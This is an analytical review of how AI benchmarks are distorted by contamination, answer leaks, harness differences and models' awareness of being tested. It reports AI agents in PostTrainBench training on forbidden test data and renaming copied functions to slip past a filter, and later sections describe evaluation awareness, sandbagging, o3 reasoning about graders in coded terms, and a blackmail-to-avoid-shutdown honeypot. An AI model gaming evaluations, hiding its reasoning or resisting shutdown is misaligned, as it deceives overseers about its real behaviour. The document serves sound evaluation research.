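SWE-bench was built from 12 public Python repositories, so models were always likely to have seen some of its material in training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes how the company first tried to fix the benchmark's other faults. In 2024, engineers reviewed 1,699 of its problems, with three assigned to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

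OpenAI's February 2026 audit, described earlier, covered 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had tests that reject correct solutions. Three reviewers had approved each of those problems two years earlier. Even if the other 362 problems in the benchmark were all sound, 16.4% of it would be faulty.

Frontier models recited some fixes from memory, which is stronger evidence of exposure for some bugs than for others. Many programmers would repair a one-line mistake in the same way, but a model is unlikely to produce by chance a long patch with the same names and comments as the original. Even when a recited fix shows that the model has seen it before, it doesn't show how many points the model gained as a result. A model may also benefit from a fix that it can't recite.

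Exposure and faulty tests make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the bug report never mentions, an agent that works from the report will usually fail, while one that remembers the original fix can pass. An agent that solved all 418 problems without faulty tests would score 83.6%. To score higher, it would have to guess or remember what the 82 faulty tests require. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect more exposure rather than better programming.

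OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer represented real gains in software development, and stopped using the benchmark. Epoch AI rates it "Flawed" on its September 2026 page *SWE-bench Verified*.

Others still use the benchmark, including Prime Intellect in its example training run. It can still show whether a small model improved during a run, because the base model's exposure affects the scores both before and after the run. But it is a poor way to rank frontier models whose training data outsiders cannot inspect.

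### When agents do the training

Developers rarely publish enough for outsiders to see how test material enters training. Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) made the process visible in *PostTrainBench* by giving the developer's job to AI agents and keeping the code they wrote. Each agent received a small base model, the name of a benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU, and had to train the model to do as well as possible on that benchmark. The leading agents made three attempts at each of the 28 combinations of four base models and seven benchmarks.

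The instructions barred agents from training on the benchmark's questions or answers, changing the evaluation script or starting with any other model. Agents could run the evaluation script as often as they liked, so they could choose between versions of their model by test score. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained base models and 51.1% for the versions tuned by the models' developers.

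To check for cheating, Rank and colleagues had another agent, running GPT-5.1 Codex, read the code from each run. They told it the code was a student's work and listed permitted and forbidden uses of data. If it found a violation, the run received the base model's score. In the later and larger part of the study, it flagged contamination 23 times, across five agents.

| Agent | Average score | Contamination the audit found |
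|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% | 12 flags in 84 runs, 8 of them on HumanEval |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.6% | None |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 17.8% at high effort, 13.8% at medium | One substantive flag |
| Kimi K2.5 | 10.3% | Violations on four benchmarks |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 9.5% | Violations on GPQA and BFCL |

Opus 4.6 had only 12 runs on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, so if each flag belongs to a different run, the audit flagged two-thirds of them. Those runs received the base model's score, so the violations probably lowered Opus 4.6's average.

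Some agents loaded the test questions directly as training data. MiniMax M2.5 trained ten times on all 448 questions of GPQA, the science benchmark, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Others copied test questions into scripts presented as generating new examples. Opus 4.6 once added "_custom" to the names of copied functions and left the logic and tests unchanged. In another run, it used a public dataset containing problems derived from HumanEval, a form of overlap that is much harder to notice.

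Renaming functions can defeat a simple filter. In a run that Rank and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a filter for HumanEval material that dropped any training text defining a function with one of about 70 listed names. The filter matches a name only when a bracket directly follows it, so it would miss a function with "_custom" added to the end of its name.

Some cases may have been accidental. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained three of the four base models on test data from BFCL, a function-calling benchmark. The public copy of BFCL labels its evaluation data "train", which could also mislead a human developer in a hurry.

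Rank and colleagues' data only weakly support their suggestion that more capable agents break the rules more. The best agent, Opus 4.6, had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs, but the second-best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had none. Kimi K2.5 attempted each combination only once, for 28 runs, and had violations on four benchmarks, so it broke the rules in at least 14% of its runs, a rate no lower than Opus 4.6's. All these rates also depend on a judging model whose errors nobody has measured, as the paper acknowledges.

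### Answers that turn up during the test

An agent with web access may find a benchmark's answers while taking the test, as happened on SWE-bench Pro. Blocking a website, as Dan and colleagues did, removes legitimate documentation along with the answers and changes the rest of the agent's search, so some of the drop in score could come from these effects. Luo and Peng raise this objection to blocking in general, and they designed a test called AcquaBench to avoid the problem.

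The experiment used 135 suitable questions from HotpotQA, each requiring facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each model answered each question under three conditions. In the clean runs, it could search only the benchmark's own sources. In the correct-answer runs, one source had an extra sentence that stated the answer. In the wrong-answer runs, the same source had the same sentence with a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

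| Model | Clean | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The difference between the clean and correct-answer runs is the total effect of the leak, including any effect of the extra sentence itself, which might steer the agent towards a useful source whatever answer it contained. The correct-answer and wrong-answer runs differ only in the stated answer, so comparing them removes that effect. The gap between them was 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points, so the models' success depended on the leaked answer being right.

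That gap combines the help from a correct answer with the harm from a wrong one. For Llama, the correct answer raised the score by 18 points over the clean runs, and the wrong answer lowered it by 8. Luo and Peng caution that their comparison can't cleanly separate the two effects.

Leaks can also distort a ranking. In the clean runs, the larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points. With the correct answer available, it trailed by 0.6 points, a gap too small to show a real reversal. The leak turned a similar share of each model's failures into successes, and the smaller model had more failures to begin with. A benchmark with many leaked answers would therefore tend to give weak and strong agents similar scores.

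Evaluators who read an agent's records can miss such leaks. Luo and Peng tested a simple detector that looks for a single source containing both the question's words and the agent's answer. They measured how often it scored a leaked success higher than an honest one, where 50% is no better than guessing. When one sentence contained the whole answer, the rate was 93% to 97%. When they split the answer between two sources, one linking the question to a code and the other linking the code to the answer, the leak still made a difference of 12 to 15 points between correct-answer and wrong-answer runs. But the detector's rate fell to 38% for one model and 14% for the other, which means it scored most leaked successes below honest ones.

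In *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should judge the whole record of what an agent saw and did, because a correct final result can be reached in very different ways. AcquaBench supports this argument but also shows that inspecting each page separately isn't enough. AcquaBench can't show how often agents find leaked answers in ordinary use, because Luo and Peng planted every leak. They also tested only short factual questions and three open models, and their two-source experiment covered 36 questions and two of those models.

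### Where practice ends

Training on a test question is clearly contamination, but training on new tasks that a developer writes to resemble the test is harder to classify. In one PostTrainBench run, Opus 4.6 looked up which BFCL questions its model had failed and generated training data for those kinds of failure. Kimi K2.5 read the files of HealthBench, a medical benchmark, to find out how often each theme came up and what the graders rewarded, then wrote matching examples.

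Rank and colleagues list both as contamination, but the written rules for their judge allowed agents to view test questions and to train on similar data that didn't overlap with the benchmark. The rules also required the judge to flag unclear cases, and two careful judges could disagree about the same code.

This is arguably a form of practice. Students work through past papers, and engineers improve a product by studying the tests it fails. If a model handles dates badly in function calls, exercises with dates should make it more useful. A developer who isn't allowed to look at failures will have trouble correcting them.

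The objection is that information from the test still reaches the model, even if no words match. A developer who works from a list of failed questions will cover the gaps this test happens to expose but miss others that are just as common. The score then rises by more than the ability it is supposed to measure.

Both sides could settle part of this by testing the model on new tasks of the same kind, written by someone who hasn't seen the training data. If a model improves from 40% to 70% on the benchmark and from 40% to 62% on the new tasks, about 22 of the 30 points reflect better performance on that kind of task. The other eight, allowing for random error, are probably specific to the benchmark. Evaluators would need a third set of tasks, in unfamiliar environments, to find out whether the 22-point improvement extends to other work.

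The answer also depends on what a developer claims. The small model Gemma-3-4B scored 89% on BFCL after the agent GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained it, against 67% for the version that Google had tuned. Rank and colleagues point out that Google was training a general assistant, while the agent optimised for one benchmark. The 89% is good evidence of how well the model makes function calls of the type in BFCL, provided the judge was right to clear the run, but it is no evidence that the agent built a better assistant.

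Published comparisons can mix agents that were trained in the test domains with agents that were not. Dong and colleagues compare their model, Agent-Reflex, with NoisyAgent on versions of τ²-Bench and VitaBench with added errors. They took NoisyAgent's scores from its own paper. NoisyAgent's developers had trained it with RL in the same domains as the tests, while Agent-Reflex had no training in those domains. NoisyAgent scored 14.2% on VitaBench and Agent-Reflex scored 12.3%, but the gap may partly reflect this difference in training rather than how well each agent copes with errors. Dong and colleagues disclose the difference in an appendix.

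## What experiments show about performance outside the training setup

Training can raise an agent's score on new tasks in two ways. The agent may get better at the work itself, or it may get used to the harness, learning how to format a tool call, where to put the answer, and when to stop. Lee and colleagues call these task competence and interface competence. A company that always runs its agent in one harness benefits from both, but skill with that harness may help little in another.

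### Reading a two-by-two test

An evaluator can look for the difference by testing the agent before and after training, on practised and new tasks, in the training harness and a new one. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Training harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Practised tasks | 30% → 80% | 20% → 45% |
| New tasks | 30% → 60% | 20% → 32% |

In the training harness, the agent gained 50 points on practised tasks and 30 on new ones, so about 20 points came from knowing the practised tasks. In a different harness, the gain on new tasks was only 12 points. A developer who reported only the rise from 30% to 60% on new tasks would leave out that 18 of those 30 points depended on the harness.

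The comparison needs scores from before training because one harness may be harder to use. After training, the agent does 28 points worse on new tasks in the new harness, but 10 points of that gap existed before training.

The agent may know how to solve many more of the tasks than the 12-point gain suggests, but fail because it still writes tool calls in the old format. The table doesn't show whether the agent lacks a skill or can't use it, so Lee and colleagues designed an experiment that distinguishes the two.

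### Training in one tool-call format

Lee and colleagues used distillation, training Qwen3-4B to imitate successful attempts by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. They used the benchmarks MedAgentBench (medical records), AppWorld (simulated apps), Reasoning Gym (computer-generated puzzles) and BFCL (function calls). All the test tasks were new, so the experiment covers only the bottom row of the table above.

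BFCL's multi-turn tasks give the cleanest comparison. Their four harnesses use the same tasks, functions, limits and grader, and differ only in the system prompt and the format of the calls and results. These are the success rates, averaged over four training runs for each trained model:

| Format of the training examples | Native tool calls | JSON | Python-style calls | XML (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
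| No training | 44.6% | 33.5% | 28.2% | 20.6% |
| Native tool calls | 53.8% | 0.1% | 14.2% | 1.3% |
| JSON | 23.4% | 47.7% | 30.7% | 15.8% |
| Python-style calls | 31.5% | 33.8% | 47.7% | 17.8% |
| All three | 60.2% | 50.2% | 49.1% | 20.5% |

Training on native tool calls raised the model's score in that format by 9 points but left it almost unable to work in JSON. A team that tested only in the training harness would have seen the improvement and missed the loss.

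The model trained on all three formats did best in each of them, with gains of 16 to 21 points. In XML, which it was not trained on, it did no better than before training. Results in the held-out harness varied on the other benchmarks. The three-harness model rose from 49.0% to 68.7% on MedAgentBench and from 4.5% to 20.7% on AppWorld. On Reasoning Gym's easier puzzles, it fell from 20.8% to 13.1% in the held-out harness, Aider, but rose from 18.8% to 56.6% in Terminus-2, one of its training harnesses.

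The three-harness models also had more training examples, which might have explained their advantage. To check, Lee and colleagues trained two models on 108 MedAgentBench examples each, one with examples only from the benchmark's own harness and the other with equal numbers from three harnesses. In the benchmark's own harness, the single-harness model scored 47.3% and the mixed model scored 43.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. In the other two training harnesses, the mixed model was ahead by 14 and 15 points. So the variety of harnesses matters even when the amount of data is the same.

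### Practising the harness without the problem

Lee and colleagues devised "harness rehearsal" to find out whether the models had failed to learn the tasks or just couldn't use the harness. They replaced each task's instruction with one that gave away the solution, so the model only had to carry it out. A BFCL rehearsal might tell the model to list a folder's files and create a file named after the first one. For Reasoning Gym, the model copied a supplied answer into a file without seeing the puzzle.

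They then tested four versions of the model in a target harness. One had no extra training, one had learned from solved tasks in other harnesses, one had only rehearsed in the target harness, and one had done both. These are averages over four training runs:

| Benchmark and target harness | No training | Solved tasks from other harnesses | Rehearsal only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL multi-turn, native tool calls | 44.6% | 12.8% | 31.1% | 56.8% |
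| MedAgentBench, Terminus-2 | 5.0% | 6.2% | 12.3% | 40.5% |
| Reasoning Gym easy, Terminus-2 | 18.8% | 20.2% | 19.7% | 39.1% |
| Reasoning Gym hard, Terminus-2 | 16.4% | 11.9% | 14.3% | 28.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 8.5%, 32.5% and 58.8% for the three trained BFCL models, but those figures come from a single run.

On BFCL, the model that had learned from other harnesses scored 12.8%. Adding rehearsal raised its score to 56.8%, far above what rehearsal achieved alone, so the model must have learned something about the tasks that it couldn't use without rehearsal. It couldn't use it because it often wrote tool calls out as text in one of the formats from training. In the worst runs, about 40% of its turns contained such a call, compared with about 1% with rehearsal.

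Rehearsal in the wrong harness lowered the BFCL score from 23.6% to 13.5% in the run used for that check. Leaked task knowledge doesn't explain the result, because the model with both kinds of training did much better on the six of MedAgentBench's ten task types that the rehearsals didn't cover. It scored 42.2% on those six, compared with about 9% for models with only one kind of training.

The pattern did not hold everywhere. On MedAgentBench, with native tool calls as the target, rehearsal alone scored 39.6% and the combination scored 36.6%. On Reasoning Gym's easier puzzles, rehearsal alone reached 48.8% when the larger Qwen model supplied the demonstrations. The trained model had started at 18.8%, so it gained 30 percentage points by practising how to copy answers into a file. Anyone who saw only the starting and final scores would probably have attributed the gain to better reasoning.

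### What reinforcement learning changed

Lee and colleagues also trained the original Qwen3-4B with GRPO in a single harness and tested it in four:

| Benchmark | Training harness | Other harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | The benchmark's own: 36.1% → 59.8% | Terminus-2: 5.0% → 5.0%; native tool calls: 24.3% → 25.1%; XML: 50.1% → 57.2% |
| Reasoning Gym easy | Terminus-2: 18.8% → 41.1% | mini-swe-agent: 58.7% → 59.9%; Goose: 24.6% → 28.7%; Aider: 20.8% → 22.0% |

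They emphasise that RL, unlike distillation, did not reduce performance in the other harnesses. But RL raised the model's score by 22 to 24 points in the training harness and by only 0 to 7 points elsewhere. The test had just 61 medical tasks, so a 7-point change is within the margin of error.

RL gains spread further when the model had first learned from examples in three harnesses. On MedAgentBench, RL in Terminus-2 alone then raised the Terminus-2 score from 27.3% to 53.1% and the score with native tool calls from 56.4% to 66.9%. The held-out XML score fell from 71.8% to 69.5%, a change too small to mean much.

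These results don't establish that RL is safer than distillation in general. The distillation runs used a learning rate ten times as high and trained the model on every token in the record, including the harness's text. The RL runs lasted only about 12 to 15 steps. A commercial run of a thousand steps might make a model much more dependent on one harness.

The study is also limited because it held out only one harness per benchmark and left out cases where harnesses offer different tools. A second small model, Gemma-3-4B, mostly behaved the same way, but after training in three harnesses on Reasoning Gym, its score in Aider fell from 16.4% to zero. The test tasks were also very similar to the training tasks. Reasoning Gym's test puzzles, for example, came from the same 96 generators with a different random seed. The study therefore provides much more evidence about new harnesses than about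 new environments.

### New environments in a familiar harness

Raoof and colleagues kept five whole benchmarks out of their development decisions. Comparing their 32-billion-parameter model with the Qwen3-32B it started from shows how much of the gain carried over:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (used in development) | 29.1% | 54.0% | 24.9 |
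| Terminal-Bench 2 (used in development) | 7.5% | 26.2% | 18.7 |
| Aider Polyglot | 28.9% | 32.4% | 3.5 |
| BFCL | 68.3% | 85.9% | 17.6 |
| MedAgentBench | 6.8% | 47.8% | 41.0 |
| GAIA | 9.7% | 23.6% | 13.9 |
| FinanceAgent | 9.3% | 44.0% | 34.7 |

The average gain is about 22 points on both the development benchmarks and the held-out ones. This is good evidence that the training helped in environments the team had not targeted.

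The harness was not new, however, because Raoof and colleagues generated most of their training examples in Terminus-2 and also tested in it. This may explain much of the largest gain. Before training, Qwen3-32B scored 6.8% on MedAgentBench. Yet when Lee and colleagues ran the same model in the benchmark's own harness, it solved 50 of their 61 test tasks at least once in four attempts. The two figures count success differently and come from different sets of tasks, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The model could probably already do many of these tasks, and part of what it learned was how to do them in Terminus-2.

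In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe a much larger model with a similar design. They trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 15,000 synthetic terminal tasks, with a reward based on how many of a task's tests passed. They used the same software stack, including Harbor and Terminus-2, for training and testing, but took no training tasks from the three test suites.

| Test suite | Starting model | After supervised training | After RL |
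|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | 43.8% | 49.4% | 64.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard (100 tasks) | 20.0% | 28.3% | 38.0% |
| Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench (46 tasks, average partial credit) | 18.9 | 23.6 | 27.9 |

The 64.0% is probably a little high because Yang and colleagues tested the model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 every ten steps and reported the peak, at step 110. If 11 checkpoints were equally good and each made three attempts per task, picking the best would add about 3 to 5 points, by the method used earlier for Terminal-Bench 2. RL would still account for a gain of roughly 10 points. The published training curve covers only Terminal-Bench 2.1, so picking the best checkpoint should have had less effect on the scores for the other two suites.

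The Terminal-Bench Hard results support the claim that the model improved on harder tasks. But the suite may not be entirely separate from the training tasks, because Yang and colleagues cite the same earlier work for the suite and for the method that generated those tasks. The smaller gain on the long-horizon suite suggests that less of the improvement carries over to very long jobs. The model trails Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9 points on that suite, although it leads Sonnet by 12 on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

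Yang and colleagues call their training data "fully out-of-distribution" with respect to the evaluation. The tasks were different, but all three suites test terminal work in Terminus-2, the harness T1 trained in. They acknowledge that the frontier models in their comparison had not trained for this harness. T1 beats GPT-5.4 there by 64.0% to 54.8%, but GPT-5.4 scores 77.3% on a public leaderboard in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, though other settings may also differ. T1's lead is therefore weak evidence of which model would do better in a product.

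Yang and colleagues could test how much of the gain depends on Terminus-2 by running the starting model, the supervised model and T1 in a harness that none of the three models had trained in. They would also need to use the same turn limit for every run, because more turns could raise a score without any change in the model. The paper gives a maximum of 60 turns for all three suites, but its detailed analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.1 reports an average of 94.4 turns and a maximum of 500.

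### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives Astra's scores in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue.

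| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline figures of 62.7% and 99.9% come from different levels of effort. At matching levels, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 to 81 percentage points.

This is strong evidence that Astra's score depends on the harness, but it doesn't show why. Any model might do better with access to its earlier reasoning, because it has more information to work with. OpenAI may also have trained Astra with these features switched on, in which case the Standard harness would be unfamiliar to it. To tell these explanations apart, evaluators would have to switch the features on one at a time and include models with known training histories.

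OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar improvement for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model than Astra, and credits it to retained reasoning and compaction. But Sol is also an OpenAI model, so this result doesn't settle whether the cause is extra information or familiarity with the setup.

Comparing models across harnesses can badly exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how press coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a gap of 92 points. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, so the like-for-like improvement was 55 points.

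### A benchmark gain from 2,500 purpose-built tasks

Prime Intellect says that it and NVIDIA built 2,500 "verified enterprise tasks" to train a model called Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. It reports on its homepage that the model's score on the public split of AutomationBench-AA rose from 34.0% to 57.7% after about 11 hours of GRPO on 128 GPUs. The value of this result as evidence depends on what the developers held out of training, which the homepage doesn't specify.

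AutomationBench tests whether agents can complete business workflows across several applications. The automation company Zapier built it with Prime Intellect's verifiers library, so the new training tasks could easily have shared the benchmark's format, harness or simulated applications.

If the 2,500 tasks used the benchmark's own applications and tools, the 23.7-point gain shows that training helped the agent with new instructions in a familiar environment. If the developers built different applications and did not use AutomationBench until the end, the same gain would be evidence of a more general skill.

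The test tasks were also public, so whoever wrote the training tasks could have studied them, as some agents in PostTrainBench did. Scores on private tasks, in a second harness, and on another company's office benchmark would narrow down what the model learned.

### A common harness or the product's own

ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to give every company's model the same minimal interface. Without a common harness, a better score may come from better engineering around the model. ARC Prize also argues that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through this minimal interface.

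A shared harness gives every model the same conditions, but those conditions can suit some models better than others. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through one harness on seven benchmarks, keeping each benchmark's own rules for success, and compared the results with published scores from the original harnesses. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 28.7%, while the older GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. They suggest that GPT-4o's wordier replies delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. Other conditions may also have changed since the original tests, but this result is a poor reason to choose GPT-3.5-Turbo over GPT-4o.

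People who use a product get the model and its harness together, so testing the model in that harness better predicts what they will experience. It is also a better way to find out the most a model can do. An evaluator who had tested Astra only in the Standard harness would have seriously underestimated it. However, a company can tune its harness to a benchmark, and outsiders may not be able to run another model in it.

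Evaluators can publish both scores, clearly labelled, as ARC Prize now plans to do. In a post on its model Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA reports scores from 65% to 70.4% on SWE-bench Verified across five harnesses. This narrow range is reassuring for anyone using one of the five, but it may not hold for a sixth if NVIDIA trained the model in all of them.

A common harness also stops being neutral once some of the models being compared have trained in it. Terminus-2 was created to test agents on equal terms, but T1 and the model from Raoof and colleagues have since trained in it. To compare such models fairly with models that haven't, evaluators need to know which harnesses each model trained in and include at least one harness that is new to all the models.

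## How training changes a model's behaviour under test

An evaluation with new tasks, a sound grader and an unfamiliar harness can still mislead, because the agent may have learned to recognise tests in general. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably in a test. It matters most in alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, for example whether it stays honest when a lie would help it. Recognising a test doesn't help a model solve an arithmetic problem, but it may lead the model to behave better than it otherwise would.

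### A better result from the same behaviour

Many alignment evaluations use honeypots, artificial scenarios that offer the agent a tempting and apparently safe opportunity to misbehave. In one Anthropic honeypot, the agent works as an assistant at a fictional company and learns that it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down.

A developer might train on scenarios like this and reward the agent for declining. If the agent wrote "this looks like a test" before declining, GRPO reinforces that sentence along with the decision. The evaluation may use a different company, different emails and a different crime, so a search for text shared with the training scenarios would find nothing. But the evaluation would still have the familiar signs of a test, such as a convenient secret and a threat to the agent.

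If the agent recognises a share q of the test scenarios, misbehaves at rate b₁ in those and at rate b₀ in the rest, the evaluator measures:

m = q·b₁ + (1 − q)·b₀

A hypothetical agent misbehaves in 1% of the test scenarios it recognises as tests and 10% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of them, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 8.2%. If training raises its recognition to 80%, the measured rate falls by about two-thirds, to 2.8%, even though the agent behaves exactly as before in each kind of scenario. In real use, where it rarely suspects a test, its rate would stay close to 10%.

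A model that recognises a test can also do worse on it. If it expects a high score to block its release, it may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

### Three measures that can disagree

| Measure | How evaluators take it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted statements | A reviewing model searches the agent's reasoning and output for remarks about testing | Recognition that the agent doesn't write down |
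| Answers to a direct question | Evaluators show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test | Whether the model would have considered this without the question |
| Internal activations | A program looks for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that separates test prompts from ordinary ones | Whether the pattern stands for "test" or for something that accompanies tests, such as exam-style wording |

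Results from the UK AI Security Institute suggest that a model can mention testing more often without being better at recognising tests. Anthropic reproduces these results in the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on capabilities and safety that it published with the model. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing unprompted in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked the models to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as earlier models.

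None of the three measures shows whether recognition affects the model's behaviour. To find out, researchers have to change the recognition and see whether the behaviour changes. One method is steering, in which they add a chosen pattern to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model writes.

### A rise without alignment training

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, published measurements from one stretch of the RL that produced OpenAI's o3. Over that stretch, the model went from saying it was in an alignment test in 2% of alignment-test samples to saying so in 20.6%. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines the same run more closely. The run trained capabilities, came before any safety training and included no alignment environments, so practice on similar tests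 can't explain the rise. The rate stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model hadn't simply started to mention alignment tests everywhere.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya also measured a broader habit they call "metagaming", which is a model's reasoning about grading or oversight that isn't part of the scenario's story. In tabletop games, the word means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model can metagame without deciding whether it is in training, a test or real use, and it can be wrong about what the grader wants. On an impossible coding task, for example, the model considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround.

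Metagaming rose on both the alignment tests and OpenAI's internal engineering tasks. In a scenario that tempts the agent to falsify logs, it increased steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so the rise wasn't just a result of the model writing more.

Comparing two versions of one test shows that the incentive mattered. In both, the model was told that it was being evaluated. In one, it was told that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and in the other, that scoring below the threshold would. During training, reasoning about the evaluation increased only in the first version, where the model had a reason to underperform. Since the model had the same information about being evaluated in both versions, the increase means that it became more likely to reason about the evaluation when doing so could affect the consequences.

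The September 2025 work found that statements of this kind causally affected how often the released o3 misbehaved. It is less clear why the statements increased, because nobody repeated the run with part of the training removed. One plausible explanation is that a model scores better on hidden tests if it reasons about what they check. Good programmers do this too, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't regard metagaming as harmful in itself. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments, so the habit doesn't seem to have depended on the model being rewarded for cheating.

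OpenAI then trained the model for alignment. The next table compares a late checkpoint from the capabilities training with the released o3:

| Test | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Questions with a reason to underperform | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

The apparent success in the last row has two possible explanations. The model may have learned to keep honest logs for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about the grader. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still working on a way to tell these apart. Even the visible reasoning was hard to read, because the model had begun to use words like "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for the people or programs checking it. The researchers found these terms only through long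 manual review, and a search for "test" or "grader" would have missed them.

### Four stages of Olmo 3

Unlike o3, Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from several stages of its training, so outsiders can rerun these measurements on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared internal activations with written statements at four stages, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

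To read the activations, they wrote 16 pairs of short prompts. One prompt in a pair might tell the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer of the model, they averaged the differences:

v = (1/16) Σ (a_real − a_test)

Here a is the list of activations at the prompt's last token. The researchers scaled v to length one and scored each new prompt by how far its activations extended along v, so a high score meant "more like real use". They then checked whether these scores separated real conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. They measured the separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen test prompt. Random guessing gives 0.5.

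Even before fine-tuning, the checkpoints could separate the two kinds of prompt to some degree. Supervised fine-tuning improved the separation, which changed little afterwards. In the finished models, the best layer scored above 0.7.

For the written statements, a judging model read three responses to each of 1,000 MASK questions and rated the signs of awareness from 0 to 3:

| Stage | 7B, any sign | 32B, any sign | 32B, explicit statement or changed strategy |
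|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% | 0.1% |
| Preference training | 2.5% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% | 0.1% |

Almost all of the apparent rise during training in the middle columns consists of remarks that the judge rated weak or ambiguous. Clear signs of awareness, if anything, became rarer in the larger model, although the numbers are tiny. The rates are far below the 20.6% for o3, perhaps because MASK consists of questions and doesn't put an agent into an elaborate scenario.

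The internal score and the written statements were almost uncorrelated across individual prompts. The strongest correlation at any layer of any model was below 0.19, and randomly chosen directions produced correlations about as strong. A developer therefore can't substitute one measure for the other.

In the models Heidari and colleagues tried, steering towards the "test" side of the direction v raised the judge's average rating by between 0.2 and 1.5 points on the 3-point scale. The direction can therefore cause a model to talk about tests. The experiment doesn't show that it causes the model to behave better or worse, or which training data strengthened it. The direction may also partly reflect differences in subject and style between ordinary conversations and benchmark questions.

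### Taking the lookalike tests out of training

Anthropic came closer to testing a cause, by removing some suspect training data between two models.

Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 refused or called out the scenario as a test in about 13% of conversations generated by the company's automated auditor, a model that invents situations to provoke bad behaviour. In its own tests, Apollo Research found that Sonnet 4.5 unambiguously referred to being tested in 58% of cases, against 22% for Opus 4.1, and couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception. Anthropic didn't fully know why the model made such remarks, but expected a link to safety training that had expanded to cover behaviour similar to what the tests measured. Consistent with this, its review of training transcripts found similar remarks largely in environments about high-stakes alignment problems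 for agents, while a small review of capability evaluations found none.

On about 52,000 prompts from the suite that includes the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 took deceptive actions twice. This may be partly because it recognised that it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to artificial scenarios, misaligned behaviour increased in some cases. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* quotes the company's conclusion that this internal recognition "grew more salient during training". The article adds that, even with those patterns suppressed, the model was still at least as aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests doesn't explain all of the improvement.

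Anthropic decided not to publish full results from the suite for Claude Haiku 4.5. According to a passage the software developer Willison quotes from the model's card, the suite consisted of many variants of three scenarios, and Anthropic expected the model to recognise them even where it didn't comment on them.

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed the categories of training data that it thought had increased models' awareness of being tested. Unlike Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 was never trained on prompts resembling honeypots. It was trained on dilemmas that users brought to it in ordinary conversation, where an unethical solution was possible and convenient.

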